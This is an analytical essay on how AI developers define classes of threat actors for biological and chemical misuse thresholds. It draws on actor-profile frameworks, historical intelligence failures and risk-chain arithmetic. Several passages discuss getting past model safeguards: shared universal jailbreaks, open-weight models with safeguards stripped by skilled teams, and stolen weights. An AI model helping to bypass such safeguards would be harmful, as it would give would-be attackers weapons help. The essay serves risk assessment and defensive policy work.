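Zhang found that the twelve developers differ widely in how much they specify about the actor. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's biological threshold refers only to someone who isn't an expert in the subject. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor. Several companies use terms such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them.

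The fullest descriptions of threat actors come mainly from companies that build closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little on the subject, even though they cannot withdraw a model after a mistake. Z.AI is a partial exception, since it helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues.

Vague descriptions of actors make test results hard to compare. Suppose two developers each report that their model gives little help to low-skilled actors, but one tested undergraduates and the other tested doctoral students working outside their own field. Readers would think the results agreed, even though the developers had measured help to different groups.

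Zhang proposes describing every actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column below describes his example of a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into existing products | Makes breakthroughs new to the field | 2 of 5: runs a model independently |
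| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5: some specific expertise |
| Organization | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 people or more | 1 of 5: works alone |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 2 of 4: shared university laboratory |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months |

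A developer worried about novices might recruit undergraduates and test whether a model fills gaps in their knowledge. This researcher already has most of that knowledge, so Zhang would instead recruit people with doctorates or postdoctoral experience and test whether the model helps them plan and organize a long project. Testers could tell the model what the researcher already knows, so that it doesn't fail at steps he could do without help.

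The other tiers matter too. Participants would work alone, with a small budget for using the model and resources the testers could justify as similar to a university laboratory's. They would also need time to get used to the setup, because a confusing first hour would not stop someone who had several months.

The example is inconsistent. The researcher has little experience of AI beyond basic consumer products, which would put him in the lowest tier for technical sophistication, but Zhang places him in the second. This matters because someone in the lowest tier depends on products that other people run, usually with safeguards and logs, while someone in the second can run an open-weight model on his own equipment. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if the policy had used only the phrase "moderately skilled actor".

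Zhang based some of the tiers on real cases. A study of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin program. These figures suggest that most terrorists have little money, but the European plots were overwhelmingly conventional, so they are weaker evidence of what a biological attacker would spend.

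He would like developers to publish their profiles before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance. An outside body would check that each test matched its profile and keep a public register showing which kinds of actor nobody had tested for. This seems worth doing even if developers never agree on which actors matter most, because it would make their disagreements visible.

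### When a skilled team does the work for everyone else

A profile describes what one actor can do, but people can also use what others have done. Tse and colleagues divide those who might misuse an open-weight model into four types:

- Ordinary users don't modify the model, and rely on tricks and tools that others have published.
- Skilled developers can adjust it using a single machine and publicly available methods.
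- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build complex software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing comparable to the developer's own.

Once a professional team has published a model with its safeguards removed, Zhang's graduate researcher could use it without learning anything new, even though the team is two tiers above him in technical sophistication. A developer cannot release weights to some people and withhold them from others, so testing an open model only against what ordinary users can do to it would underestimate the danger. OpenAI avoided this mistake with gpt-oss by assuming that an expert would modify the model for a novice.

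Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the largest open models take substantial computing and expertise to run, so for now it is mostly well-resourced actors who can misuse them. An ordinary user would need a smaller model or someone willing to host the modified one. These barriers don't seem dependable, since computing is getting cheaper and hosting models for other people is a common business.

The same problem can arise with closed models if someone steals the weights. In a passage Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind argues that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from chemical and biological help are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of cybercrime syndicates. This may be true, but these actors would gain just as much from weights that someone else stole and published. Anthropic includes this possibility in its list of threats but considers it unlikely,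 because the weights are hard to steal and the thief would have to make the model widely available before the company noticed and shut it down.

People can also share jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic thinks the most likely route to serious misuse of its models is a publicly known jailbreak that works on a wide range of weapons questions without making the answers worse. In February 2026 it reported that it knew of no public jailbreak of this kind since it had strengthened its filters in May 2025. Outside testers, including people it pays to report such weaknesses, had found some privately, and fixing them had taken longer than the company hoped.

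### What a class leaves out

A threshold identifies who could get help from a model, but not how likely anyone is to cause harm with it. An estimate for a country includes a judgment of what its government intends, whereas a class of actors has no observable intentions, and developers rarely estimate how many people belong to it. Zhang's six attributes measure only an actor's means. Zhang describes the graduate researcher as "radicalized", but none of the attributes records this.

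This also makes it hard to choose which profiles to test. Five attributes with five tiers and one with four give 12,500 possible combinations. Developers can test only a few, and to choose well they would need to know which combinations are common among people who want to cause mass harm. That information is missing, which is also why Righetti's intent rates were so uncertain.

Anthropic assesses the risk qualitatively. It notes that chemical and biological attacks have been rare and caused few casualties, and cites Righetti's study as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons is "very low but not negligible". It also says it monitors changes in the number of potential threat actors, but doesn't give a figure.

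For novel weapons, Anthropic reasons that a catastrophe would require a well-resourced attempt, success in developing the weapon, and its deliberate or accidental release. It considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Readers cannot turn these words into a probability. If "plausible" means a one-in-ten chance at each step, the sequence has a one-in-1,000 chance, but if it means one in three, the chance is one in 27. An analyst following ODNI's rules would have had to use a term with a stated probability range.

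Developers could reply that they don't need to estimate the probability of an attack to justify precautions that burden users little. Anthropic argues that even a fairly modest increase in the risk of such an attack deserves high priority, because the damage could be enormous and there might be no warning. This argument is reasonable for a filter that most users never notice, but it is less convincing for withholding a model altogether, because the loss to legitimate users is large and the decision should depend on how many attacks it would prevent.

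Specifying the class of actor also helps developers design safeguards. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. It therefore concentrates on jailbreaks that keep working over a long project and worries less about those that work briefly or make the answers worse. These priorities would be wrong if a non-expert could get enough help in one session and then carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and says it would then have less confidence in its safeguards.

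### Recruiting a class for a test

The best defense of defining thresholds by class of actor is that testers can recruit members of some classes. A developer can recruit novices, give half of them a model, and compare the two groups, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. Nobody can run such a trial on a foreign weapons program. The results apply to real attackers only as far as the recruits resemble them. Volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive, but testers can at least study that difference.

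This defense works well for novices but poorly for the upper thresholds. Testers can recruit experts with doctorates, who resemble individual members of a well-resourced team, but they can't recruit a whole team with its laboratories, money and years of shared work. Anthropic asked specialists to plan difficult work with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the center of its February report, and to question the model over two days. They generally found it useful for speeding up and broadening research, but it didn't consistently produce new ideas and judged poorly which ones were worth pursuing. Some experts found some results concerning, but no result concerned all of them.

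In the Opus 4.6 system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". Zhang takes this to mean that the company could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced state programs, though the warning is about the near future. In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic judged that the model could not yet give meaningful help to already well-resourced actors developing novel weapons. But it called the risk low "with substantial uncertainty", and admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to such a program. Both documents support the view that Anthropic was relying on expert judgment because its tests could no longer settle the question.

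Anthropic's findings on known weapons have become firmer. In February, it wrote that its more capable models might meet the lower threshold, but that this was highly uncertain. In June, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it placed Mythos 5 between the lower and upper thresholds but wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Under the current definition, a model can give such help and still fall below the upper threshold, because it can be very useful to a team of specialists without replacing the rare expert they lack. Anthropic added protections against novel weapons anyway. It had taken a similar precaution in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer comfortably rule out the need for them.

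Anthropic reached the same two conclusions in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most recent models. It treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known weapons, but judges that the model cannot replace the scarce expertise needed for novel ones. The judgment about novel weapons depends heavily on a small number of experts. That judgment is also easier to justify than the opposite one, because the threshold covers the whole process from design to use. Evidence of a serious weakness at one stage is enough to place a model below the threshold, but showing that a model had crossed it would require evidence about every stage, including some that nobody could ethically test.

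## How intelligence estimates fared when the actor was not a known state

AI developers set thresholds by describing types of people because they don't know who might misuse a model. American intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem several times since 1957. They had to judge countries with no known weapons program, and later groups and individuals that few analysts had thought to study. Historians and official inquiries have since established enough about the outcomes to check those judgments.

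### Forecasting the next nuclear powers

In the late 1950s, officials in Washington worried about which country would follow the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in building nuclear weapons. They called this the "fourth country" problem. After France tested a bomb in February 1960, they began to speak of the "Nth country", because nobody knew how many more would follow. The declassified estimates from the first ten years appear in the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). Analysts went through the candidates one at a time. The State Department's *Nuclear Weapons and Delivery Capabilities of Free World Countries* (1961) describes their task that year as estimating "the capabilities and intentions" of each.

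The table compares some of their forecasts with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1957 | An increasing number of countries would almost certainly obtain nuclear weapons within ten years | France tested in 1960 and China in 1964; Israel had a weapon by May 1967, according to the historian Avner Cohen |
| June 1957 | An even chance of a Japanese bomb; a Swedish capability likely | Neither country built one |
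| June 1963 | No widespread proliferation within ten years | Correct |
| June 1963 | A first Chinese test possible in early 1964, but more likely in late 1964 or beyond | China tested in October 1964 |
| June 1963 | Israel would probably try to produce a weapon in the next several years unless outside pressure deterred it | Correct |
| October 1964 | A better than even chance that India would decide within a few years to develop weapons | India tested a device in May 1974 |
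| December 1964 | Israel had probably decided not to build weapons | Wrong |
| August 1974 | South Africa was highly unlikely to face a threat in the 1970s serious enough to start a weapons program | South Africa started one in the 1970s and eventually built six weapons |

This is a respectable record, though some of the successes were partly luck. The analysts dated the Chinese test by assuming the bomb would use plutonium from what they believed was a reactor in recent photographs, but China used enriched uranium.

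CIA analysts were better at judging which countries could build a nuclear weapon than which ones would. *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (CIA, 1963) identified eight countries, besides the existing nuclear powers, with the physical and financial resources to build one within a decade. It estimated that Canada could test a device one to two years after deciding to, sooner than Israel, Sweden or India, but Canada never decided to. Only China and Israel built weapons in the next ten years, so a forecast based on capability alone would have predicted four times as many new nuclear powers as there were.

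President Kennedy came close to making that mistake in March 1963, when he warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The analysts were more cautious three months later because they also considered motives. They wrote that political determination and strategic aims would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill.

Analysts' judgments of intent were still weak. In 1957 they did not know that France had already made its basic decisions. In 1960 they assumed that the Soviet Union might still help China, but Moscow had already ended its assistance. Naval intelligence dissented and was right. Two estimates written six weeks apart, in October and December 1964, differed on Israel and Sweden.

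But the agencies could address these weaknesses because they knew which countries to ask about. After the 1958 estimate, the board that approved such documents listed the gaps in its information, and the State Department sent the list to embassies and asked for more reporting. At the embassy in Sweden, the economics counselor thought the estimate exaggerated Swedish potential, while the army attaché largely agreed with it. AI assessors have no equivalent of embassy staff to ask about the intentions of people they can't identify.

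In *Prospects for Further Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1974), CIA analysts judged that signs of a secret program were "virtually certain" to reach the outside world, because the work involved many people and facilities over a long period. But they expected the information to be "intermittent and inconclusive" and did not expect to predict a first test. Their summary named more than a dozen countries that could build weapons or might want to, but not North Korea, which tested its first device in 2006.

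The estimate covers terrorists only briefly. Four of its 122 numbered paragraphs deal with the theft of weapons or materials, and even those are partly about theft by governments. According to the National Security Archive, the estimates of the 1950s and 1960s did not anticipate nuclear terrorism at all. A CIA study of December 1975 predicted that nuclear explosives would "sooner or later" come within the reach of terrorist groups, but more than 50 years later no group is known to have obtained one.

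### The Livermore experiment

While analysts were estimating what governments could do, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California tested what a few scientists could do with published information. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" and with access only to unclassified technology, could produce a credible weapon design.

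Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe how the experiment worked. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and ask for unclassified technical support, including computing, but they had to avoid classified information. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that a colleague's reaction couldn't give them hints.

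The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three, ending with a hypothetical test in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies. The State Department announced that three young physicists, working part-time, had achieved a workable design. Officials concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible nuclear weapon.

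This was an early attempt to set what AI assessors would call a baseline. It had only one team and no comparison group, so it could not show how much difference any particular source made. The physicists also weren't novices. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the summary report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, noting that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

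The team also designed a weapon but did not build one. They assumed that their imaginary country would supply the factories, several hundred workers and the nuclear material, which remains the main barrier to building a weapon. Selden later said that a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could build one.

The experiment therefore supports both sides of the argument about information. A small team learned from public sources what many people had assumed was secret, yet few countries went on to build nuclear weapons and no terrorist group did. Something other than a lack of information was holding people back. Biological work doesn't depend on a material as scarce as plutonium, and most cyberattacks need no special material, so the nuclear record is less reassuring about either.

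### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Spokesman-Review reported that the attack killed 12 passengers and injured more than 5,000. The US Senate opened hearings that October, and its investigators asked what American agencies had known beforehand.

Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) that no US law enforcement or intelligence agency had considered Aum Shinrikyo dangerous before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. One counterterrorism officer told them that Aum was "not on anybody's radar screen". In their preliminary findings, the staff wrote more mildly that US services had not "fully appreciated" the group. Senator Sam Nunn went further and warned that the intelligence services could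 not be relied on to give adequate notice of such threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vulnerable to Cult Attacks, Sen. Nunn Says*.

The FBI revealed less in public. In *Statement of John P. O'Neill* (1995), O'Neill, an FBI section chief, told the senators that the bureau had opened its criminal investigation in response to the Tokyo attack, which had injured two Americans. He would not confirm whether there had been any other investigations, because that information would be classified. His testimony fits the staff's conclusion but doesn't prove it. The agencies apparently still knew little that autumn. The CIA's *Possible Threats by Aum Shinrikyo to US Interests*, written before a November summit in Osaka, based its discussion of a possible threat partly on an article in a Japanese magazine.

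Aum was hard to overlook. The staff estimated that it had 40,000 to 60,000 members, more of them in Russia than in Japan, and over $1 billion in assets. It recruited scientists and shopped for equipment and weapons in several countries. It had used sarin at least once before the subway attack, in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in June 1994. Some American companies became suspicious of what Aum wanted to do with their products, and some sales fell through, but other companies didn't ask how Aum would use what it bought.

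Ownership was the first of the five parts of a country estimate to fail. American analysts had not recognized Aum as the possible owner of a weapons program, so they had no file in which to record a suspicious purchase. Nobody had begun an estimate, so nobody paired the group's capability with its intent, chose indicators to watch or stated how uncertain they were. The signs were there, but the staff noted that US intelligence was apparently concentrating on state weapons programs.

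The method could still have worked on Aum. The group had a leader who gave orders, laboratories on its own property and a long record of purchases, so an analyst who treated it like a small hostile government would probably have learned a good deal. A person working alone with an AI model would give analysts much less to find. Aum is therefore a better example of the danger of an incomplete list than of what happens when there is little to observe.

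### Al-Qaeda's biological program

Al-Qaeda, by contrast, was a well-known threat. Its leader, Osama bin Laden, had said publicly in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and American agencies had been following him for years. Even so, they underestimated the group's biological weapons work.

A commission that President George W. Bush set up in February 2004, usually called the WMD Commission, revealed intelligence analysts' errors about al-Qaeda's biological weapons program. Its March 2005 report calls the main disease agent "Agent X" to avoid revealing what the government had learned. Before the war in Afghanistan, analysts had judged it "highly unlikely" that al-Qaeda had acquired two other dangerous agents, and they had no credible reports that it was trying to. After the war, investigators found that the program had operated for two years before September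 2001. It had several sites in Afghanistan, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff.

CBS News reported that the United States discovered this work only after removing the Taliban from power. According to the commission, al-Qaeda was further along with Agent X than the agencies had believed, but did not have a functioning weapon.

In this case the agencies knew who owned the program and had good evidence of intent, but they lacked a view of the sites. Small laboratories using ordinary equipment in a country with no American embassy produced few signs, so analysts underestimated capability, and their indicators did not warn them in time. The pre-war judgment about the two other agents shows how a lack of reports can mislead. It is reassuring only if a real program would probably have produced some, and analysts had little reason to assume that in Afghanistan.

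The commission thought the difficulty was becoming more general. Long before anyone could consult a language model, a chapter of its report, *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response*, described the expertise needed for such weapons as increasingly widespread and concluded that the agencies had "not kept pace".

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great" and arrived within weeks of the September 11 attacks, so al-Qaeda was an obvious suspect.

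The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory in Maryland who had been advising investigators. The bureau had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill. It later cleared him, and the government paid him a settlement. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

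If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, almost every part of a country estimate would have failed. The material belonged to the American government, not a foreign program. The usual signs of a weapons program would not have been informative at a laboratory whose job was to work with anthrax. Ivins's capability was known and officially approved. Only his intent would have made him dangerous, and no intelligence agency was assessing the intent of the government's own scientists. The useful indicators would have been personal, such as his mental health and his unusual hours in the laboratory, which an employer is better placed to notice than an intelligence service.

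Investigators instead worked backwards from the material to the people who had access to it, which narrowed a very large population of possible suspects to a manageable number. They could do this only after the attack, and only because access to the material was restricted. The closest equivalent in AI is the provider of a hosted model tracing a suspicious request to an account.

### Iraq in 2002, with a known owner

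The agencies failed over Aum and the anthrax letters, but they also misjudged Iraq, where they knew whom to assess. Iraq is the best test of whether that knowledge is enough. In October 2002 analysts had a named government, a leader with a record of using chemical weapons, and years of reports from international inspectors. They wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

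After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. According to the WMD Commission's summary, the group found that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to produce nuclear weapons after 1991, and that it had no stockpiles of biological agents, no mobile biological factories and no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons. The agencies had been right about little except that Iraq's missiles exceeded the range the United Nations allowed. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told the president that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments".

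Analysts knew who would own any weapons in Iraq, but the rest of their method failed. Their evidence was poor, and some of it was false. The claim about mobile biological factories came mainly from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had invented it and whom American intelligence had not properly questioned. Analysts inferred intent from Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. They also treated the absence of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, so almost no finding could have changed their minds. The estimate conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified.

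The commission found no sign that political pressure had made analysts change their judgments, though it had no authority to examine how policymakers used them. An earlier mistake partly explained those judgments. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much more advanced than the agencies had thought, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again.

So within about two years, the same agencies underestimated a terrorist group and overestimated a state. A reader could not have corrected for both errors by assuming that intelligence is generally too alarmist or too relaxed. In Iraq, unlike in the other cases, investigators could go to the suspected sites and find out what had been there. An assessor who overestimates the danger from millions of unidentified AI users may never find out that the estimate was wrong.

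### Models of unknown terrorists

After 2001 the US government had to choose which vaccines, detectors and medicines to buy to defend against biological attacks. It needed to compare many possible attacks without knowing who might carry them out. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 disease agents by risk.

The model was an event tree, a diagram that breaks a possible attack into a sequence of steps, each with several branches. Some branches represented terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use and what kind of target to attack. Others represented events outside their control, such as whether the authorities stopped them. Specialists estimated a probability for each branch. DHS then multiplied the probabilities along every path and combined them with the estimated damage to calculate a risk for each agent.

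Engineers developed this technique for nuclear power plants and similar systems, where it works well because equipment failures aren't timed to do the most damage. In 2008 a National Research Council committee criticized DHS for treating terrorists' decisions like equipment failures. It recommended modelling terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals. The committee also found mathematical mistakes in the assessment and more detail than the data could support, and advised against basing decisions on it until DHS had corrected it.

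To see how much the objection about choice can matter, suppose a terrorist group can carry out attack X, which would kill 1,000 people on average, or attack Y, which would kill 800. Suppose also that specialists put the chance of X at 70% and Y at 30%.

| | Deaths from X | Deaths from Y | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new defence | 1,000 | 800 | 940 |
| Defence against X, probabilities unchanged | 100 | 800 | 310 |
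| Defence against X, group switches to Y | 100 | 800 | 800 |

According to the event tree, the defence saves 630 lives per attack. If the group notices the defence and switches from X to Y, the defence saves 140. A government that relied on the larger number might spend far too much on protection against X and do nothing about Y.

Defenders of event trees reply that the specialists could revise their probabilities for each defence, or take them from a separate model of how terrorists decide. They could, but then the difficult part of the analysis is modelling those decisions. An attacker may also know less about the defences than the committee's approach assumes, or prefer a familiar method even when another would be deadlier. Fixed probabilities are probably good enough to rank dangers roughly, but bad for estimating the value of a safeguard.

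The same weakness would affect an AI hazard assessment that used Righetti's model for GovAI to estimate how much harm a filter on one company's AI would prevent. A determined user might switch to a competitor's product or an open-weight model, and the filter would then prevent much less harm than a calculation with fixed rates suggests.

### The Lugar survey

Another way to handle unknown attackers is to ask specialists for an overall probability. Senator Richard Lugar did this in a survey published in June 2005, which 85 people who worked on national security and proliferation answered. On average, they estimated about a 30% chance of an attack with a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world in the following ten years, and about the same for a major biological attack and for a major chemical attack. The average was about 40% for a major radiological attack, which spreads radioactive material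 by conventional means. Nearly four in five thought terrorists were a more likely source of a nuclear attack than a government.

By June 2015 no nuclear, biological or radiological attack of this kind had occurred. In August 2013, however, a major chemical attack with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States held the Syrian government responsible.

This survey is hard to score, although critics sometimes treat such surveys as evidence that specialists exaggerate. The four average probabilities add up to 1.3, so the survey implied an expected 1.3 kinds of attack, and one happened. If the four were independent and every estimate was exactly right, there was still a 29% chance that no nuclear, biological or radiological attack would happen. The result is compatible with good forecasts and with forecasts that were several times too high.

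The averages also hid a good deal of disagreement. For a nuclear attack, the median was only 20%, but a minority gave very high numbers that raised the average. The attack that did happen was carried out by a state with a known chemical weapons program, which a conventional country estimate would have been well suited to assess. The survey gives little support to the idea that asking for one overall number is a good way to anticipate unidentified attackers, but it doesn't refute the idea.

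### Applying this record to AI

The nuclear forecasts offer the clearest lesson for AI assessors because they involve more cases than the others. Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons than chose to, and analysts did best when they considered motives as well as capability. This fits Righetti's expectation that attacks would increase more slowly than the number of capable people. But governments give up a good deal by building nuclear weapons, including allies and trade, so the proportion of capable governments that built them can't be used to estimate the proportion of capable individuals who would carry out an attack.

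The non-state cases support the narrower conclusion that a list of known dangerous actors can be badly incomplete, and that actors on the list may still be assessed badly. They cannot show how often this happens. Even if Aum, al-Qaeda and the anthrax letters were a random sample and all three counted as failures by the agencies, the true failure rate could be as low as about 37%, using the usual 95% standard. The sample is far from random, because people study the cases that ended in an attack or a scandal.

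Successes attract less attention than failures. O'Neill also told the Senate in 1995 about four anti-government extremists who had made the poison ricin from publicly available instructions and planned to kill a deputy US marshal. The FBI intervened in time, and all four were convicted. Ordinary police work uncovered a plot that no country estimate would have found. He described another man who had used false credentials to get plague bacteria from a supplier. The authorities arrested him before he opened the vials. Nobody knows how many similar plots were never discovered, so the rates of failure and success can't be calculated.

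None of the historical cases closely matches the person AI developers worry about most. Aum and al-Qaeda had money, premises and followers, and Ivins had spent his career working with anthrax. The extremists with the ricin were amateurs, but they planned to kill only one person. The record contains no novice who caused mass deaths with a biological weapon, but it doesn't show whether such attacks are rare because people lack the skill or because few want to try, a question the 2026 Livermore workshop left open.

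## Whether AI help matters more in many weak hands or a few strong ones

AI might enable novices to kill large numbers of people, or it might mostly help the states and organized groups that were already dangerous. A list of weapons programs covers most of the risk if a few strong actors still account for most of it, but leaves most of it out if many weak actors do, however well analysts assess the programs listed.

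### The risk-chain model

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) treat a biological attack as a chain of N steps, from intent to the event itself, all of which an actor must complete. Cassidy Nelson also co-wrote the TIME article that accused AI companies of imagining the wrong attacker.

The model makes two main assumptions. The first is that actors' power (roughly their skill, money and organization) follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and the number of actors falls steeply as power rises. The second is that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero for the weakest to almost one for the strongest.

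If f(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance of passing one step, the expected number of successful attacks from actors of that power is

f(x) × s(x)^N

The first factor favours weak actors because there are so many of them, but the second favours strong actors, and more so with each extra step.

Simple formulas can illustrate how the answer depends on N, the number of steps. If f(x) is proportional to x^−α and s(x) = x/(1 + x), an actor with power 1 has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. These formulas are only illustrative, and other S-shaped curves would give different numbers. Setting the derivative to zero shows that successful attackers most often have power N/α − 1, which gives them a 1 − α/N chance at each step. With α = 2, that chance is 80% for ten steps, 60% for five and 33% for three. With two steps it falls to zero, and the weakest actors become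 the most common successful attackers.

According to the abstract of *Who Should We Fear More*, any attack would probably come from a highly powered actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors "can quickly overtake" highly powered ones. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits an actor most.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, summarizes the conclusion differently, writing that Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors, taken together, pose most of the danger. Their model predicts this for a short chain of steps, and Montague may have been thinking of their warning that biotechnology is shortening the chain. But they concluded the opposite for a long chain, so anyone who cites the model has to say how many steps they think remain.

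### Ten strong actors and 100,000 weak ones

For example, suppose there are 10 strong actors who pass each step with probability 0.9, and 100,000 weak ones who pass each step with probability 0.2. Each actor attempts one attack.

| Case | Expected successes, strong actors | Expected successes, weak actors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| Five steps | 5.9 | 32 |
| Ten steps, weak actors improve from 0.2 to 0.4 at every step | 3.5 | 10.5 |
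| Ten steps, weak actors improve to 0.4 at eight steps only | 3.5 | 2.6 |

With ten steps, an attack is about 340 times as likely to come from the strong actors as from the weak ones, but with five steps it is more than five times as likely to come from the weak ones. The weak actors become the more likely source when the number of steps falls from seven to six.

AI could put the weak actors ahead without removing any steps. If it doubles their chance at each of the ten steps, their expected successes rise about a thousandfold, because the ten doublings multiply together. They overtake the strong actors once their chance of success reaches about 0.36 per step. But the help has to be broad, because a model that doubles their chance at eight steps and does nothing for the other two still leaves them behind.

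A small improvement adds more risk when it goes to strong actors. Raising their chance of success at each of the ten steps from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 2.5 expected successes. Raising the weak actors' chance from 0.2 to 0.3, a much bigger improvement, adds only about 0.6. But the strong actors can't succeed more than ten times in total, because there are ten of them and each tries once. AI that helps everyone a little therefore mainly makes existing programs more dangerous, while the weak actors account for far more of the added risk if the help is large.

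Equal intent is an unrealistic assumption, but changing it affects the result less than one might expect. If only a tenth of the weak actors tried, they would need a 0.45 chance of success per step to overtake the strong ones, instead of 0.36. This is because the calculation multiplies by skill ten times, but by intent and damage only once each. In the case where the weak actors reach 10.5 successes, the strong ones would still cause more expected deaths if each of their attacks killed more than about three times as many people.

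The group average can be very misleading. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 weak actors are fairly competent and pass each step with probability 0.7, while the other 99,000 pass with probability 0.195. The average is still 0.2, but the expected number of successes at ten steps rises from 0.01 to 28, almost all of them from the competent 1%. Sandberg and Nelson avoid this problem by spreading actors over a range of power. It remains for an assessor who works with classes such as "novice" and for a trial that reports only an average.

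The example is also a reason to treat cyberattacks separately. When a model carries out most of the steps in an attack by itself, few steps depend on the person's own power, which is when weak actors overtake strong ones.

### One step much harder than the rest

Montague thinks one step in the biological chain, testing, is so difficult that the other steps hardly matter. He argues that an agent capable of causing a global catastrophe would have to spread widely by itself, be unfamiliar to the people defending against it, and be developed through repeated rounds of design and testing, like any other technology. A developer has to test how a new agent spreads because that depends mostly on the world it is released into and can't be calculated in advance. He estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps. He doesn't expect AI to help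 much, because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data rather than a lack of intelligence.

If he is right, only a developer with large resources and a firm intention to do harm could succeed. Lone individuals lack the resources. States have them but generally avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to fight. That leaves mid-sized organizations with an ideological motive, and he names Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees as the models. He would put less effort into controlling access to biotechnology and more into intelligence collection, since testing on this scale is expensive and leaves traces.

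The arithmetic supports him, given his premise. Suppose each weak actor has a 0.4 chance of success at each of the first nine steps and a one-in-a-million chance at the tenth, while each strong actor has chances of 0.9 and one in ten. The expected number of successes is then 0.39 for the strong actors and about 0.00003 for the weak ones. No amount of AI help with the first nine steps would close that gap, because even certain success at all nine would raise the weak actors' figure only to 0.1.

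Montague's premise has little support. He offers his model because empirical data are lacking, and he gives no measurement to support his range, which spans a factor of a thousand. His argument also doesn't cover known diseases, whose spread is already familiar. He accepts that an attacker could use one, but expects much less damage because defenders would know what they were facing. Righetti's population estimate is about those attacks. Both could be right, since weak actors could come to account for most of the risk of a serious epidemic while a few well-resourced actors still account for most of the risk of the very worst epidemics. Anthropic divides its two biological thresholds in roughly this way.

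### Trials with novices on written tasks

The model requires an estimate of how much AI raises a weak actor's chance of success at each step. Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out every step, so they test some harmless ones.

In early internal trials in 2025, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to the decision to apply ASL-3 protections to that model. They also note that earlier studies of this kind were extremely small, with 8 to 10 participants, for example. In groups of that size, one unusually able person can noticeably change the result. The trials were a reasonable basis for a precaution, but they are weak evidence for the size of the effect, and the model is long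 out of date.

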